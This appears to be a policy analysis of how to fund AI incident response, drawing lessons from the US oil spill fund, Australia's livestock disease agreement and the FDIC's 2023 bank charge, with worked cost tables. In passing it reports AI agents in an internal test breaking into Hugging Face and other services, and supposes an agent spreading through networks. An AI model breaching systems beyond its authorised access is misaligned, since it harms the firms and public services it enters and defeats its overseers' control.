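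Many AI incidents would involve several responsible parties, as a polluted landfill often does, rather than one obvious source, such as a tanker. One firm trains a model, another retrains it, a third builds it into a product and a fourth gives that product access to its computers. If each could be held liable for the whole cost, claimants would pursue the richest firm, which would then sue the others. The Oil Pollution Act avoids much of this by naming in advance who pays first. An AI law could name the developer for a hosted model and whoever runs the copy for a downloadable one, and let them recover costs from others afterwards.

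### What would serve as the barrel

An AI fund would need something to tax that officials can measure and firms can't easily hide. The tax base should also bear some relation to the risk.

| Levy base | What it would reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Models that earn money | Internal tests and free downloadable models |
| Computing power | Training, internal tests and customer use | Computers abroad or outside large data centres |
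| Usage | Customers' requests to hosted models | Downloaded copies, and internal tests unless firms count them |

A levy on revenue would be the easiest to check, because auditors already examine revenue. A levy of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of annual revenue would raise $100 million a year. The oil spill fund's tax of nine cents on a $70 barrel is a similar proportion, about 0.13 percent. But AI that earns no revenue can also cause incidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and no customer was paying for their work. A company that sells many other products also has some freedom to decide how much of its income to attribute to AI.

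A levy on computing power would apply to such tests. At one cent per GPU hour, a million chips running all year would bring in about $88 million. One cent is less than 1 percent of the lowest value that experts put on a GPU hour in OpenAI's investigation. The rate would need frequent revision because newer chips do more work in an hour. Weather forecasters would also have to pay unless the law exempted them.

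Usage is the closest equivalent to barrels of oil as a basis for a fee, because it measures how much of the product people consume. But a flat fee per request would charge the same for a recipe as for a request that gives an agent access to a bank's accounts. A fee based on the amount of text a model processes would be fairer to light users, though that amount is still a poor measure of risk.

The oil levy also has a gap. In 2011 the IRS decided that crude oil from oil sands was exempt, but the fund still pays to clean it up when it spills. An AI fund would have the same gap if it charged only for hosted models but also responded to incidents with downloadable ones, and it would seldom find anyone to repay the cost of those incidents.

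The best compromise is probably a levy on revenue, with an extra charge on the computing power used to train a very large model. The extra charge would also cover developers that give their models away, and it would be due before release, while the developer still has money. Such a levy could affect prices and make it harder for new firms to enter the market, but the effect should be small at these rates.

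### Who could spend the money, and on what

The oil fund works quickly because the officer in charge of the clean-up can also spend money on it. For AI incidents, the obvious US counterpart is the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, through whom shutdowns would be ordered under the AI Kill Switch Act. With a fund, the agency could order a shutdown and pay a hospital's overtime on the same day. But it might order shutdowns too readily if the fund covered the cost, so large advances should require a prompt explanation to Congress, as they do for oil.

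An AI officer would often have to spend money before knowing whether anything had happened. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight just to confirm that a weakness existed. The oil law covers a substantial threat of a spill as well as an actual spill, and an AI fund would need to cover threats too. The fund could release a small sum after a credible report and require stronger evidence before paying for a full recall.

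An AI incident fund would also need its own version of the National Contingency Plan, because without an agreed list of necessary work, victims could bill the fund for security improvements they had been postponing for years. The Oil Pollution Act covers spills that reach or threaten American waters and shores, and a fund with the same territorial limit would have paid Australia nothing for an incident involving an American company's agent.

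American law also gives oil spill responders some protection from lawsuits, and such protection would probably matter more in AI. A security firm that shuts down the wrong server could stop a hospital's bookings. A firm that enters someone else's computer to delete a dormant copy of a model might break hacking law. Rivals may hesitate to lend a detection tool if they could owe damages when it fails. Protection could bring in help sooner, but it should cover only work that the officer has authorised, and exclude gross negligence and the developer that caused the incident. It would be fairer for the fund or that developer to cover the hospital's losses than to leave the hospital to bear them.

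Proof of ability to pay would be harder to enforce for AI models than for ships, because a model doesn't have to pass through a port. A government could forbid data centres and cloud companies to run a large model whose developer had no financial guarantee. That would work fairly well for hosted models, but it would do little about a model that a foreign developer posts online and users run on their own machines.

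### The worked incident with a fund

In the worked incident, A spends $100 million on its own response and the fund advances the other $300 million. If the fund had the Coast Guard's powers, public agencies could get their $100 million at once, half from the annual allotment and half as an advance. Deployers and third parties would bill A first and, when A had not paid in full after 90 days, claim from the fund. The fund recovers the last $50 million A owes and divides the remaining $250 million among B, C and D by revenue.

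| Who bears the cost | Causer pays, no fund | Fund, repaid by rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $150m | $150m |
| Developer B | $0 | $56m |
| Developer C | $0 | $83m |
| Developer D | $0 | $111m |
| Deployers | $100m | $0 |
| Third parties | $67m | $0 |
| Public agencies | $83m | $0 |
| Total | $400m | $400m |

The three rivals need not pay immediately. A levy that raised $100 million a year from them would refill the fund in two and a half years, costing B about $22 million a year, C $33 million and D $44 million. D would pay the most although its models played no part in the incident. An equal charge would cost each rival $83 million in total. If all four developers had put in the $250 million before the incident, A would have paid $25 million while it was still in business.

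The fund alone gives A no better reason to act, since A loses its $150 million either way. A conditional liability limit like the one in the oil law would help. Suppose A's liability is limited to $120 million, including its own spending, and A loses this protection if it conceals the incident or disobeys an order. If A acts promptly, it pays the fund $20 million and keeps $30 million. The rivals' bill rises from $250 million to $280 million. The limit is worthwhile for society if it raises the chance of avoiding the $2 billion loss by at least 1.5 percentage points. The rivals would avoid only $600 million of that loss, so they need the chance to rise by at least 5 percentage points to benefit.

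Requiring proof of ability to pay would change the result more. If A had needed a guarantee for $400 million before releasing its model, the guarantor would have covered the missing $250 million and the rivals would have owed nothing. But a guarantor would have wanted to inspect a firm with only $150 million before promising to pay the rest, and might have refused.

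## Australia's livestock disease agreement

Australia's governments and livestock industries have agreed in advance how to divide the cost of responding to an outbreak of animal disease. They keep very little money ready for the next outbreak, unlike the US oil spill fund, which holds billions of dollars for future spills.

Australian governments and livestock industry bodies signed the Emergency Animal Disease Response Agreement in 2002, according to Animal Health Australia's *What is the EADRA?* The parties are the national government (the Commonwealth), the six states, two territories and 14 national bodies for industries such as eggs, pork, wool and horse racing. Animal Health Australia, a company whose members include these governments and industry bodies, manages the agreement. The current text, Animal Health Australia's *Government and Livestock Industry Cost Sharing Deed* (2026),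 is a binding contract.

### Four categories of disease

The deed's principle is that those who benefit from stopping a disease should pay a fair part of the cost. The deed sorts more than 60 diseases into four categories.

| Category | Main effect of the disease | Example | Governments pay | Industries pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm to people or wildlife, perhaps little to livestock | Rabies | 100% | 0% |
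| 2 | Major national losses, or slightly smaller ones with significant harm to health or the environment | Foot-and-mouth disease | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | Significant but generally moderate national losses, with little or no harm to people or the environment | African swine fever | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | Mainly lost farm production | Equine influenza | 20% | 80% |

Taxpayers cover 80 percent of the cost of fighting foot-and-mouth disease, even though it rarely infects people, because an outbreak could close export markets and damage the whole economy. A quick response would therefore benefit many people who own no cattle. Eradicating equine influenza mainly benefits horse owners, so their industry pays most of the cost.

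The Commonwealth pays half of the governments' share. The states and territories divide the other half, usually according to how many animals they have and what their farms produce. If a disease affects several industries, those industries divide their share according to the value of their output, adjusted for how much the disease matters to each.

A panel of experts recommends a category for each new disease. The panel includes an independent chair, a government vet, a specialist in the disease, an economist and a nominee from each affected industry. If the panel can't agree, the board of Animal Health Australia decides. The process can take more than six months, so the deed has a temporary rule for outbreaks that need a faster response. Governments pay the full cost of fighting a previously unknown disease until it has a category. For a known disease without a category, they pay half the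 cost, or all of it if the disease poses a significant risk to public health. A later change of category affects money already paid only if the parties agree.

### Approving and limiting the response

The chief vet of the affected state drafts a response plan, and a committee of technical experts advises on whether eradication is feasible. The plan then goes to the National Management Group, made up of the heads of the relevant government departments and the presidents of the affected industry bodies. Members must be available within 24 hours. The group decides by consensus, meaning that no participating member opposes the decision. An industry therefore has a say over money it will have to contribute, but it could also block a plan. The state can start work before the plan is approved.

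Parties agree to share costs up to 1 percent of the affected industries' annual output, or 2 percent for foot-and-mouth disease. For an AI industry with $100 billion in annual revenue, the 1 percent limit would be $1 billion. If costs look likely to exceed the limit, the group can raise it, change the plan or stop the response. The group also sets a lower working limit, and the state can spend up to that amount without asking again.

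Animal Health Australia's *EADRA cost sharing* lists overtime, extra staff, laboratory tests and essential equipment as costs the parties can share. Some costs stay with whoever incurs them, including the salaries of staff the parties would have employed anyway, vehicles and buildings, lost income, and the cost of keeping businesses running and helping them recover afterwards.

Under these rules, Services Australia could have claimed the overtime its analysts worked in response to the Medicare breach, but not their ordinary salaries. Similarly, a company could not charge an AI fund for the ordinary salaries of a security team it already employed.

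### A levy that starts at zero

Twelve of the 14 industries have arranged a levy that is set at zero until an outbreak. The wool industry has a reserve of A$5 million, and the duck industry collects a voluntary levy in advance. If an industry can't pay its share at once, the Commonwealth pays it and the industry repays the Commonwealth, generally within ten years. The interest rate equals inflation, so the industry repays the same amount in real terms.

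Egg producers have used this arrangement repeatedly. The Department of Agriculture's *Changes to the laying chickens levy rate* records that an emergency levy of 1.4 cents per chick fell to zero in July 2017 after helping to repay the cost of an earlier bird flu outbreak. The Commonwealth then covered the industry's share of three more responses, according to the Australian Government (2021). The Department of Agriculture (2021) announced that the levy would restart in July 2021 at 1.1 cents per chick. Hatcheries pay it whether or not they belong to the industry body, which limits free riding.

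Repayment is slow at that rate, because raising A$1 million takes about 91 million chicks. In AAP's *Nation free from bird flu strain, warned to stay alert*, an egg farmer complained that the industry was still paying for a 2020 outbreak when it had to start paying for the 2024 outbreaks. The total levy on laying chickens, which also funds research, rose from 15.27 cents to 26.07 cents in July 2025, according to the Department of Agriculture's *Laying chickens levy*. It is unclear how much of the increase was for bird flu.

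A levy set at zero until an outbreak avoids the idle money and guesswork of a standing fund, but it depends on a lender that can pay immediately and wait ten years for repayment. It also charges the firms in business after the outbreak, including new ones. In AI, a developer founded five years after an incident could pay for a mistake by a company that no longer exists.

### Paying owners to report early

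Farmers have a reason to hide a disease if reporting it means officials will destroy their animals. When governments order animals or property destroyed, the agreement therefore lets them share the cost of compensating the owners. State law determines the compensation.

Officials value the animals as of the day the owner reports the disease, unless surveillance has already found it. If prices have risen by the time the farm can restock, the owner can claim the difference. The parties also share payments for animals that the disease has already killed, but only if the owner reported the deaths without unreasonable delay and officials would otherwise have destroyed the animals.

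For example, if an outbreak kills 1,000 hens a day on a farm with 10,000 hens worth A$20 each, a farmer who reports it at once receives A$200,000. If the farmer waits three days and officials consider the delay unreasonable, the 3,000 dead hens no longer qualify and the payment falls to A$140,000.

The deed is meant to leave nobody better or worse off for reporting, but it excludes lost profit. The farmer who spoke to AAP said replacement birds take about six months to start laying. If the farm in the example normally made A$15,000 a month, six months without eggs would cost another A$90,000. The farmer may therefore still be tempted to delay reporting and hope that the birds have something else.

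The parties can refuse to share the cost of a payment to an owner who has been convicted of an offence directly related to controlling the disease, or whom officials suspect of fraud or false statements. The deed's exclusions do not mention poor hygiene before the outbreak, so a careless farmer who broke no such law can apparently receive as much as a careful one. The industries must write disease prevention plans, which may reduce this moral hazard, but a farmer's payment does not depend on following them.

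States also have an incentive to report quickly. A state that does not notify the other parties within 24 hours of learning about a suspected outbreak can lose its right to cost sharing, unless the National Management Group decides that the state acted appropriately.

### Bird flu in Victoria in 2024

In 2024 Victoria had what was then Australia's largest bird flu outbreak. WD News' *Avian influenza outbreak ends* (2025) reports that eight commercial poultry farms had infected birds between 22 May and 24 June. Seven had one strain and the eighth had another. Officials tested 38,000 birds and eradicated both strains.

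The parties agreed quickly. The National Management Group approved a response plan on 23 May, a day after the first positive test (*High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza (H7)*, 2024). When a separate outbreak began in New South Wales in June, the group approved a cost-shared plan within two days.

Estimating the cost was harder. On 7 June the National Management Group raised Victoria's spending limit from A$22.5 million to A$37.8 million. By mid-July the limit was A$75.49 million, more than three times the original figure, and the group had committed A$116.49 million across Victoria, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory.

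These strains were in category 2, so governments owed 80 percent. The Commonwealth's funding agreement with Victoria, Federal Financial Relations' *The National High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza (H7) Eradication Program* (2025), sets maximum contributions that match this split.

| Who pays for the Victorian response | Share | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth | 40% | A$30.2m |
| States and territories | 40% | A$30.2m |
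| Chicken, duck and egg industries | 20% | A$15.1m |
| Total | 100% | A$75.5m |

Victoria pays less than the A$30.2 million in the second row, because states that the disease never reached also contribute. The final bill may be lower, since the parties share only what Victoria actually spent.

Victoria had to spend the money first, and the Commonwealth would pay only after accepting evidence of the costs. For costs from May and June, that evidence was not due until the end of December. A state government can wait six months for A$5 million, but a small software company that had just paid for forensic specialists might not survive the delay. An AI agreement that included such companies would need to provide for advance payments.

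### Where the agreement can fail

The parties reached consensus quickly in 2024, when the poultry industry had a strong interest in stopping the disease and owed only a fifth of the cost. Consensus may be harder to reach for a category 4 disease, because the affected industry would owe four fifths.

Another problem is that the agreement can't make an industry contribute if it hasn't signed. The horse industry bodies had not signed when equine influenza reached Australia in 2007, though they have since joined. A state that compensates owners in an industry that hasn't signed normally can't share that cost if the industry produces more than A$20 million a year. This puts pressure on the industry to join, but the state bears the cost if it doesn't. Signing doesn't guarantee money either. The Department of Agriculture's *Biosecurity Levies* notes that some signatories to this agreement and its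 counterpart for plant pests had no emergency levy in place.

Parties can also dispute which category an outbreak belongs in. Severe bird flu of the H5 and H7 types is in category 2, but the mild form is in category 3. For a A$10 million response, an industry would therefore owe A$2 million if the flu were severe and A$5 million if it were mild.

New Zealand's experience shows why a binding agreement matters. Farming groups and the government had discussed a formula for sharing costs shortly before officials found the cattle disease *Mycoplasma bovis* in 2017. Federated Farmers' *Biosecurity responses*, a farm lobby's account of its own dispute, reports that the industry expected to pay 12.8 or 19.2 percent, but the government asked for 40. The two sides argued over the share during the response and eventually settled on 32 percent.

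### Sorting AI incidents by who benefits

An AI agreement could use similar categories. The table applies the livestock agreement's percentages to the $300 million of costs that parties other than developer A incurred in the worked incident.

| AI incident | Main beneficiaries of containment | Closest category | Public pays | Industry pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A business tool that makes costly errors | The developer and its customers | 4 | $60m | $240m |
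| An agent loose in many networks | Businesses and public services | 3 | $150m | $150m |
| A model that helps people make weapons | The general public | 1 | $300m | $0 |

The first two rows look reasonable, although it may take time to tell which one an incident belongs in. The Hugging Face break-in looked at first like an attack on one company, but OpenAI later found that its agents had breached four other services. The parties would need to decide whether an incident's category could change during the response, and whether anyone would get money back if it did.

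The third row is much harder to defend. A developer trains its own model and decides whether to release it, whereas farmers don't create bird flu, and their flocks can catch it from wild birds. If taxpayers paid the whole cost of containing a model that helps people make weapons, the most dangerous products would get the largest subsidy. The categories make more sense for AI if they are used to divide only the cost that remains after the developer has paid what it can.

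The rule for unknown diseases would also be a poor fit for AI. Many serious AI incidents will be the first of their kind, so governments would often start by paying the full cost. It would be better to start with an equal split and adjust it later.

### The case for a taxpayer share

The best argument for using public money is that the public often gains the most. In the worked incident, containment prevents $2 billion in harm, including $800 million to the public and $600 million to rival developers. If the rivals had to pay the full cost and could refuse, they would reject a $700 million response, even though it would prevent almost three times that much harm. If taxpayers paid half, each side would spend $350 million and save more than it spent.

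This argument is weaker if the government can compel developers to pay, as Congress does with oil companies. Even then, there is a case for some public contribution. An agency that pays part of the bill has a reason to keep it down, and governments are partly responsible for defending their own networks. Public money can also be available before anyone knows which company was at fault.

The main objection to a public share of the cost is that AI developers are often much richer than egg farmers and chose to take the risk, while taxpayers had no such choice and many may never use the product. A public share would also reduce developers' incentive to watch each other's behaviour. These objections matter most when a solvent developer is clearly at fault, since taxpayers then have little reason to pay.

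### Paying a developer to withdraw its model

Whether payment for a withdrawn model mainly encourages a developer to report faults or to be careless depends largely on how much it receives.

In the earlier example, a developer would lose $60 million by withdrawing a faulty model and expects to lose $50 million by leaving it in use. A $15 million payment would reduce the cost of withdrawal to $45 million, so the developer would withdraw the model.

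Suppose a $4 million test before release would cut the chance of such a fault from 20 percent to 10 percent. The table shows whether the test is worthwhile for the developer.

| Payment for withdrawal | Developer's loss from a fault | Average saving from the test | Worth $4m to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | $5m | Yes |
| $15m | $45m | $4.5m | Yes |
| $60m | $0 | $0 | No |

A modest payment therefore rewards developers for reporting a fault but still leaves them a reason to run the test, whereas full payment removes that reason. A scheme could also refuse to pay a developer that had skipped required tests, hidden the fault or misled investigators.

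Setting the right amount of compensation would be difficult. Hens have a market price, but most of a model's value lies in future profits, which the livestock agreement excludes. A developer may also be able to repair its model and release it again, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whereas a farmer can't get a destroyed hen back. And a developer might report a minor fault in an old model it was about to retire, to collect compensation. Paying part of the documented cost of withdrawal would be safer than paying for the model itself.

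The case for payment is stronger when a developer withdraws a model as a precaution because it may share a fault found in a rival's model. That developer is more like a farmer whose healthy birds are destroyed by officials because of an outbreak next door.

### An equal split in the worked incident

If the public and the AI industry split the $300 million incurred outside A equally, each pays $150 million. If the industry divides its half by revenue, A pays $15 million, B $30 million, C $45 million and D $60 million. A then keeps $35 million of its last $50 million, even though it caused the incident. Alternatively, A could first pay the full $50 million, leaving the public and the three rivals to split the other $250 million.

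| Who bears the cost | Equal split of $300m | A pays first, then equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $115m | $150m |
| Developer B | $30m | $28m |
| Developer C | $45m | $42m |
| Developer D | $60m | $56m |
| Deployers and third parties | $0 | $0 |
| Public | $150m | $125m |
| Total (before rounding) | $400m | $400m |

Both versions are more generous to deployers than the livestock agreement would be. Deployers would probably spend much of their $120 million on keeping their businesses running, a cost that agreement excludes. If the parties excluded the full $120 million, they would share only $180 million, or $90 million each.

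The two versions could also be combined. A would get the first if it reported the incident promptly and the second if it didn't, so reporting would be worth $35 million to A. That reward would cost the public $25 million and the rivals $10 million. The public would gain overall if the reward raised the chance of avoiding the $2 billion loss by a little over 3 percentage points, and the rivals would gain if it raised the chance by a little under 2.

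If the government lent the rivals their $135 million on the livestock agreement's terms, they could repay it over ten years at about $13.5 million a year, plus inflation. D's share would be $6 million a year.

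## The charge on US banks after the failures of 2023

Australia's livestock agreement specifies, before any outbreak, who benefits from stopping a disease. When two American banks failed in March 2023, regulators had to decide after the rescue which other banks had benefited from it, and then charge them.

### Why the government protected every depositor

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits up to $250,000 for each depositor at each bank. When a bank fails, depositors normally get their insured money within days. Uninsured depositors, who have more than the limit, may wait much longer for the rest and lose some of it.

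Silicon Valley Bank mostly served technology companies, and 88 percent of its deposits were uninsured. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When depositors realised this, they rushed to withdraw their money, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Two days later, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, where 67 percent of deposits were uninsured.

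A run can also destroy a fairly healthy bank. A company that keeps $5 million in one account to pay its staff has $4.75 million uninsured. It loses almost nothing by moving the money and could miss its payroll if it waits, so it moves the money as soon as it thinks others might. The bank then has to sell loans and bonds quickly, often at a loss, which gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. In 2023, depositors had begun to withdraw from several other banks with large uninsured deposits.

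On 12 March the Treasury Secretary, with the support of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, used a legal exception for threats to the whole financial system. The exception let the FDIC protect every depositor at both banks, though not their shareholders. The deposit insurance fund, which banks finance through regular premiums, covered the loss.

By November 2023 the FDIC estimated that loss at $18.7 billion, with $17.8 billion from Silicon Valley Bank and $0.9 billion from Signature. It attributed $16.3 billion of the total to protecting uninsured depositors (88 percent of the Silicon Valley Bank loss and 67 percent of the Signature loss). This is a sensible way to isolate the cost of the exception, because in an ordinary failure uninsured depositors share the loss with the FDIC in proportion to their claims. The fund bore the remaining $2.4 billion, which was the cost of ordinary deposit insurance.

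### How the FDIC divided $16.3 billion

The law required the FDIC to recover the $16.3 billion from banks, their holding companies or both. The agency had to consider which types of entity had benefited, economic conditions and the effect on the industry, but it could design the formula itself. Under its final rule (Federal Register, 2023), it charged each bank according to its uninsured deposits on 31 December 2022, about ten weeks before the failures.

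Each banking group could subtract $5 billion from its uninsured deposits. It then paid 3.36 basis points (0.0336%) of the remainder each quarter for eight quarters, which is $336 per $1 million each quarter.

The deduction exempted nearly all small banks. Only 114 banking groups, or 2.6 percent of the total, had to pay, and the 48 with more than $50 billion in assets owed 95 percent of the money. The FDIC preferred a deduction to a simple size threshold because a bank just above a threshold would owe a large sum while a slightly smaller competitor owed nothing.

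A hypothetical bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits pays on $20 billion after the deduction, or $6.72 million a quarter. The FDIC later cut the rate for the eighth quarter to 2.97 basis points, so the final payment is $5.94 million and the total is about $53 million. A bank with $10 billion of uninsured deposits has 40% of the larger bank's deposits but pays about 25% of its total, or $13 million.

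The first payment was due in June 2024, 15 months after the failures, and the last in March 2026. The FDIC spread the payments out to avoid draining cash from banks and to get a better estimate of the loss before it finished collecting. It could wait because the insurance fund had already paid.

### The loss kept changing

| Date of estimate | Amount to recover from banks |
|---|---|
| May 2023, proposed rule | $15.8bn |
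| November 2023, final rule | $16.3bn |
| March 2024 | $19.2bn |
| September 2025 | $16.7bn |

The estimates changed as the FDIC sold the failed banks' assets and settled claims against them. According to the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025), the agency reduced the rate for the eighth quarter because the original rate would have collected about $250 million too much. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges FDIC to pause special assessment collection* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association wanted the FDIC to go further and pause or halve the last payment.

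The association's main reason was a lawsuit over $1.71 billion that Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had kept on deposit at the bank. The FDIC had counted the parent's claim to this money as a loss. On 28 August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the agency could keep the money. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, which represented the FDIC, explains that the parent company's officers had mismanaged the bank's risks and approved a $294 million dividend shortly before it failed. The parent's liability for this was larger than its claim, so it cancelled the claim. An appeals court in New York also ruled for the FDIC on a related question in September (Russ 2026, *2nd Circ. Says FDIC Need Not File Claim To Save SVB Setoff*).

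If the judgment becomes final and nothing else changes, the loss falls to about $15 billion. Banks would get roughly a tenth of their payments back as a discount on future premiums, or about $5.4 million for the invented bank. The FDIC will review the total again after it finishes winding up the two failed banks, and can then give another discount or collect any shortfall. An AI charge would need a similar correction, because early estimates can be far too low, as they were for Victoria's bird flu response.

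The ruling also puts a small part of the cost on the party that caused it. The parent company's creditors lose $1.71 billion, about a tenth of the cost of protecting uninsured depositors, but it took almost three and a half years to establish that they should bear this loss.

### Did the banks that paid gain the most?

The FDIC's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Protecting every depositor prevented runs at other banks.
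2. Banks with more uninsured deposits were more exposed to a run.
3. Therefore, banks with more uninsured deposits gained more from the rescue.

The evidence that the rescue prevented runs is good but incomplete. The FDIC saw withdrawals of uninsured deposits slow considerably at some banks after the announcement. But the Federal Reserve announced a generous new lending programme for banks on the same day, so it is hard to say how much each measure achieved. First Republic Bank still failed on 1 May, despite the rescue.

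The link between uninsured deposits and exposure is plausible, since insured depositors have little reason to run, but exposure also depends on whether depositors trust the bank. In the first quarter of 2023, uninsured deposits fell by about 8 percent across the industry, but by only 2.1 percent at the eight largest and most connected American banks. Two of those eight gained uninsured deposits. The largest declines were at banks with between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets.

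The conclusion is therefore only roughly right. A giant bank that attracts frightened depositors may gain less from a rescue, per dollar of uninsured deposits, than a regional bank that is losing them. The giant bank might still have suffered badly from bad loans and falling markets in a wider panic. The FDIC did not estimate any bank's gain in dollars, and it probably could not have done so convincingly.

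The formula also left out the uninsured depositors at the two failed banks, who gained most directly from the rescue. They avoided about $16 billion of losses and paid nothing, because the law allowed the FDIC to charge only banks and their holding companies. Taking back part of their money would also have undone the rescue. But depositors who expect the same treatment next time have less reason to choose a safe bank, a form of moral hazard.

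### The banks' objections

The FDIC received 312 comment letters on its proposal. Most supported it, including the $5 billion deduction, which is unsurprising when so few banks had to pay. The banks that had to pay asked for changes.

| Request | Argument for it | FDIC's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out deposits secured by collateral | Secured depositors are less likely to run | Collateral can lose value in a crisis, and it leaves the FDIC less to recover if the bank fails |
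| Leave out deposits from companies in the same group | Affiliates are unlikely to withdraw in a crisis | There is no clear evidence of this, and banks' reports do not identify all such deposits |
| Charge less to custody banks, which look after investors' assets | They keep much of the cash at the Federal Reserve, and clients need it there for daily business | Clients would still reduce their balances under stress, and the banks benefited whatever they did with the cash |
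| Use deposits from a later date | Some banks no longer held the deposits | The December figure best shows how exposed each bank was before the rescue |

The FDIC was right to refuse a later date for measuring uninsured deposits. The banks that lost the most deposits in March were often those that had most needed the rescue, and a later date would have reduced their charges the most. Figures for a past date are also harder to manipulate, though not impossible. After publishing its proposal, the FDIC found that some banks had wrongly reduced the uninsured deposits they reported for December, including by leaving out secured deposits. It reviewed their methods and applied the corrections to the charge.

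One commenter objected that the largest banks had not benefited and had been a source of strength for the others. The FDIC replied that six of the eight largest had lost uninsured deposits, in one case nearly 17 percent, and that large banks gained most from general stability. This answer is fair for the six but weaker for the two that gained deposits.

Other commenters wanted riskier banks to pay more. The FDIC considered charging banks by the percentage of their deposits that was uninsured, but rejected this because a small bank and a much larger one with the same percentage could owe similar amounts. That is a good objection to using the percentage alone, but it doesn't explain why the agency could not have adjusted the dollar amount for risk.

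Another commenter pointed out that any exemption would raise the charge for everyone else, because the total was fixed. Almost every bank therefore had a financial interest in some definition, which makes it hard to judge the requests on their merits. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents the larger banks, still calls the 2023 rule "flawed in several respects", though it supported the later correction.

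### Collecting beforehand in Europe

The EU's Single Resolution Fund collected money before any bank needed it. Banks in the euro area contributed from 2016 until 2023, when the fund held at least 1 percent of the area's insured deposits, or about €78 billion. Officials can use it when they restructure a failing bank, but generally only after shareholders and creditors have absorbed losses equal to 8 percent of the bank's liabilities.

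To calculate a bank's contribution, officials subtract its capital and insured deposits from its liabilities. They then multiply the result by a risk factor between 0.8 and 1.5, which depends on things like the bank's capital, the stability of its funding and its importance to the financial system. The riskiest bank therefore pays almost twice as much as the safest one with the same liabilities. Small banks pay a fixed sum instead.

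The European design gives banks a reason to reduce their risks, because a safer bank pays less every year. It also collects from banks that later fail, whereas Silicon Valley Bank paid nothing towards the American charge. Silicon Valley Bank had paid ordinary insurance premiums, which also vary with risk, so the American system does give banks some reason to be safer. But the special charge was based on deposits held on a date that had already passed, so nothing a bank did afterwards could reduce its bill. At most, it discourages banks from relying on uninsured deposits in case there is another charge.

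Collecting beforehand also avoids sending banks a new bill during a crisis. The American charge could have harmed a weak industry, but American banks earned $290.5 billion in the year to June 2023, nearly 18 times the cost. The FDIC estimated that the banks charged would lose an average of 20 percent of one quarter's income if they recorded the whole charge at once, and that none would fall below its minimum capital. If Europe's fund runs short, officials can collect extra contributions afterwards, and they can postpone payment for any bank it would endanger.

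Risk adjustment works only if the formula identifies the right risk. Silicon Valley Bank held many government-backed bonds, which banking rules often treat as safe, so a formula like Europe's might not have given it an especially high score. Complex formulas can also lead to lawsuits. In 2021 the EU's highest court cancelled one German bank's contribution for 2017 because officials had not explained the calculation well enough. The officials had been reluctant to reveal other banks' confidential data, which partly determined each bank's contribution.

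An AI fund with risk-adjusted contributions would face both problems. A developer's risk changes with every new model, and the test results that would justify a higher charge may be trade secrets. Basing contributions on a few crude factors, such as whether a developer lets its agents use the open internet during tests, would be easier to defend than using a precise score.

### Who gains when one AI model is contained

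The clearest parallel with a bank run is a general halt. If one developer's model caused a disaster, a government might order every developer to suspend similar models, or customers might stop using them. Quick containment would spare rivals that loss. So far governments have acted more narrowly. The Commerce Department's order in June 2026 covered only Anthropic's two models, and rivals could take its customers. Like the largest banks, some developers may therefore gain from a competitor's trouble.

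Deployers benefit if containment keeps a faulty agent out of their systems or preserves a service they need. Cloud providers, which rent out the computers that run AI models, benefit because their data centres stay safe and their AI customers keep buying.

| Who gains | What officials could measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | AI revenue before the incident | Nobody knows how likely a general halt was |
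| Deployers | Spending on AI, and how fast the agent was spreading | The spread might have slowed anyway |
| Cloud providers | Revenue from AI computing | Much of it is the same money as developers' revenue |

Avoided damage to deployers is probably the easiest of these to estimate. Suppose an agent was entering 50 new companies a day before containment, and cleaning up each one cost $200,000. If it would otherwise have continued for another 30 days, containment saved $300 million. Officials could check the number of companies entered per day and the cost per company, but they would have to guess the number of days.

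Estimates of what rivals gain from avoiding a general halt are almost entirely guesswork. Suppose a halt would have cost the rivals $4 billion, and containment reduced the chance of one from 20 percent to 5 percent. The rivals gained $600 million on average. If the original chance was only 10 percent, they gained $200 million. An expert could defend either starting chance, and no later evidence would show which was right.

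Charging both developers and cloud providers on their full revenue would count some of the same gain twice, because developers pay for computing out of their revenue. Several of the largest cloud providers also develop their own models. A simple solution would be to charge cloud providers only for damage avoided in their own data centres, if they can show how much that was, and otherwise leave them out.

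Like the FDIC's charge, an AI charge could be based on a figure that firms reported before the event, and it could exempt small firms. The cost could be divided among developers by revenue and among deployers by spending on AI. But these figures can't show how much developers gained compared with deployers. The FDIC avoided this problem because it charged only banks. For AI, it would be better to set the split between the two groups by law in advance, even if the percentages were somewhat arbitrary, than to argue about it after every incident.

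Uninsured deposits also had the advantage of measuring both what a bank stood to gain from the rescue and, to some extent, the risk the bank itself posed, but an AI developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are.

### The worked incident charged by avoided loss

In the example incident, rivals and deployers gained equally from the containment, so each group pays half of the $250 million that A can't cover, or $125 million. If B, C and D split their half in proportion to revenue, they pay about $28 million, $42 million and $56 million.

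| Who bears the cost | Causer pays only | Shortfall charged by avoided loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $150m | $150m |
| Developer B | $0 | $28m |
| Developer C | $0 | $42m |
| Developer D | $0 | $56m |
| Deployers | $100m | $125m |
| Third parties | $67m | $0 |
| Public agencies | $83m | $0 |
| Total (before rounding) | $400m | $400m |

Both groups are still $475 million better off than without the containment. But deployers would have paid only $120 million if everyone had borne their own costs, so they would probably oppose this rule. They could reasonably ask why the public, which gained the most, pays nothing here when it pays a share under Australia's livestock agreement.

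The split depends heavily on the estimate of the rivals' gain. If the rivals persuaded officials that they had gained only $200 million, their bill would fall to about $63 million and the deployers' would rise to about $188 million. Each side would therefore be willing to spend millions on experts to argue over the chance of a halt that never happened.

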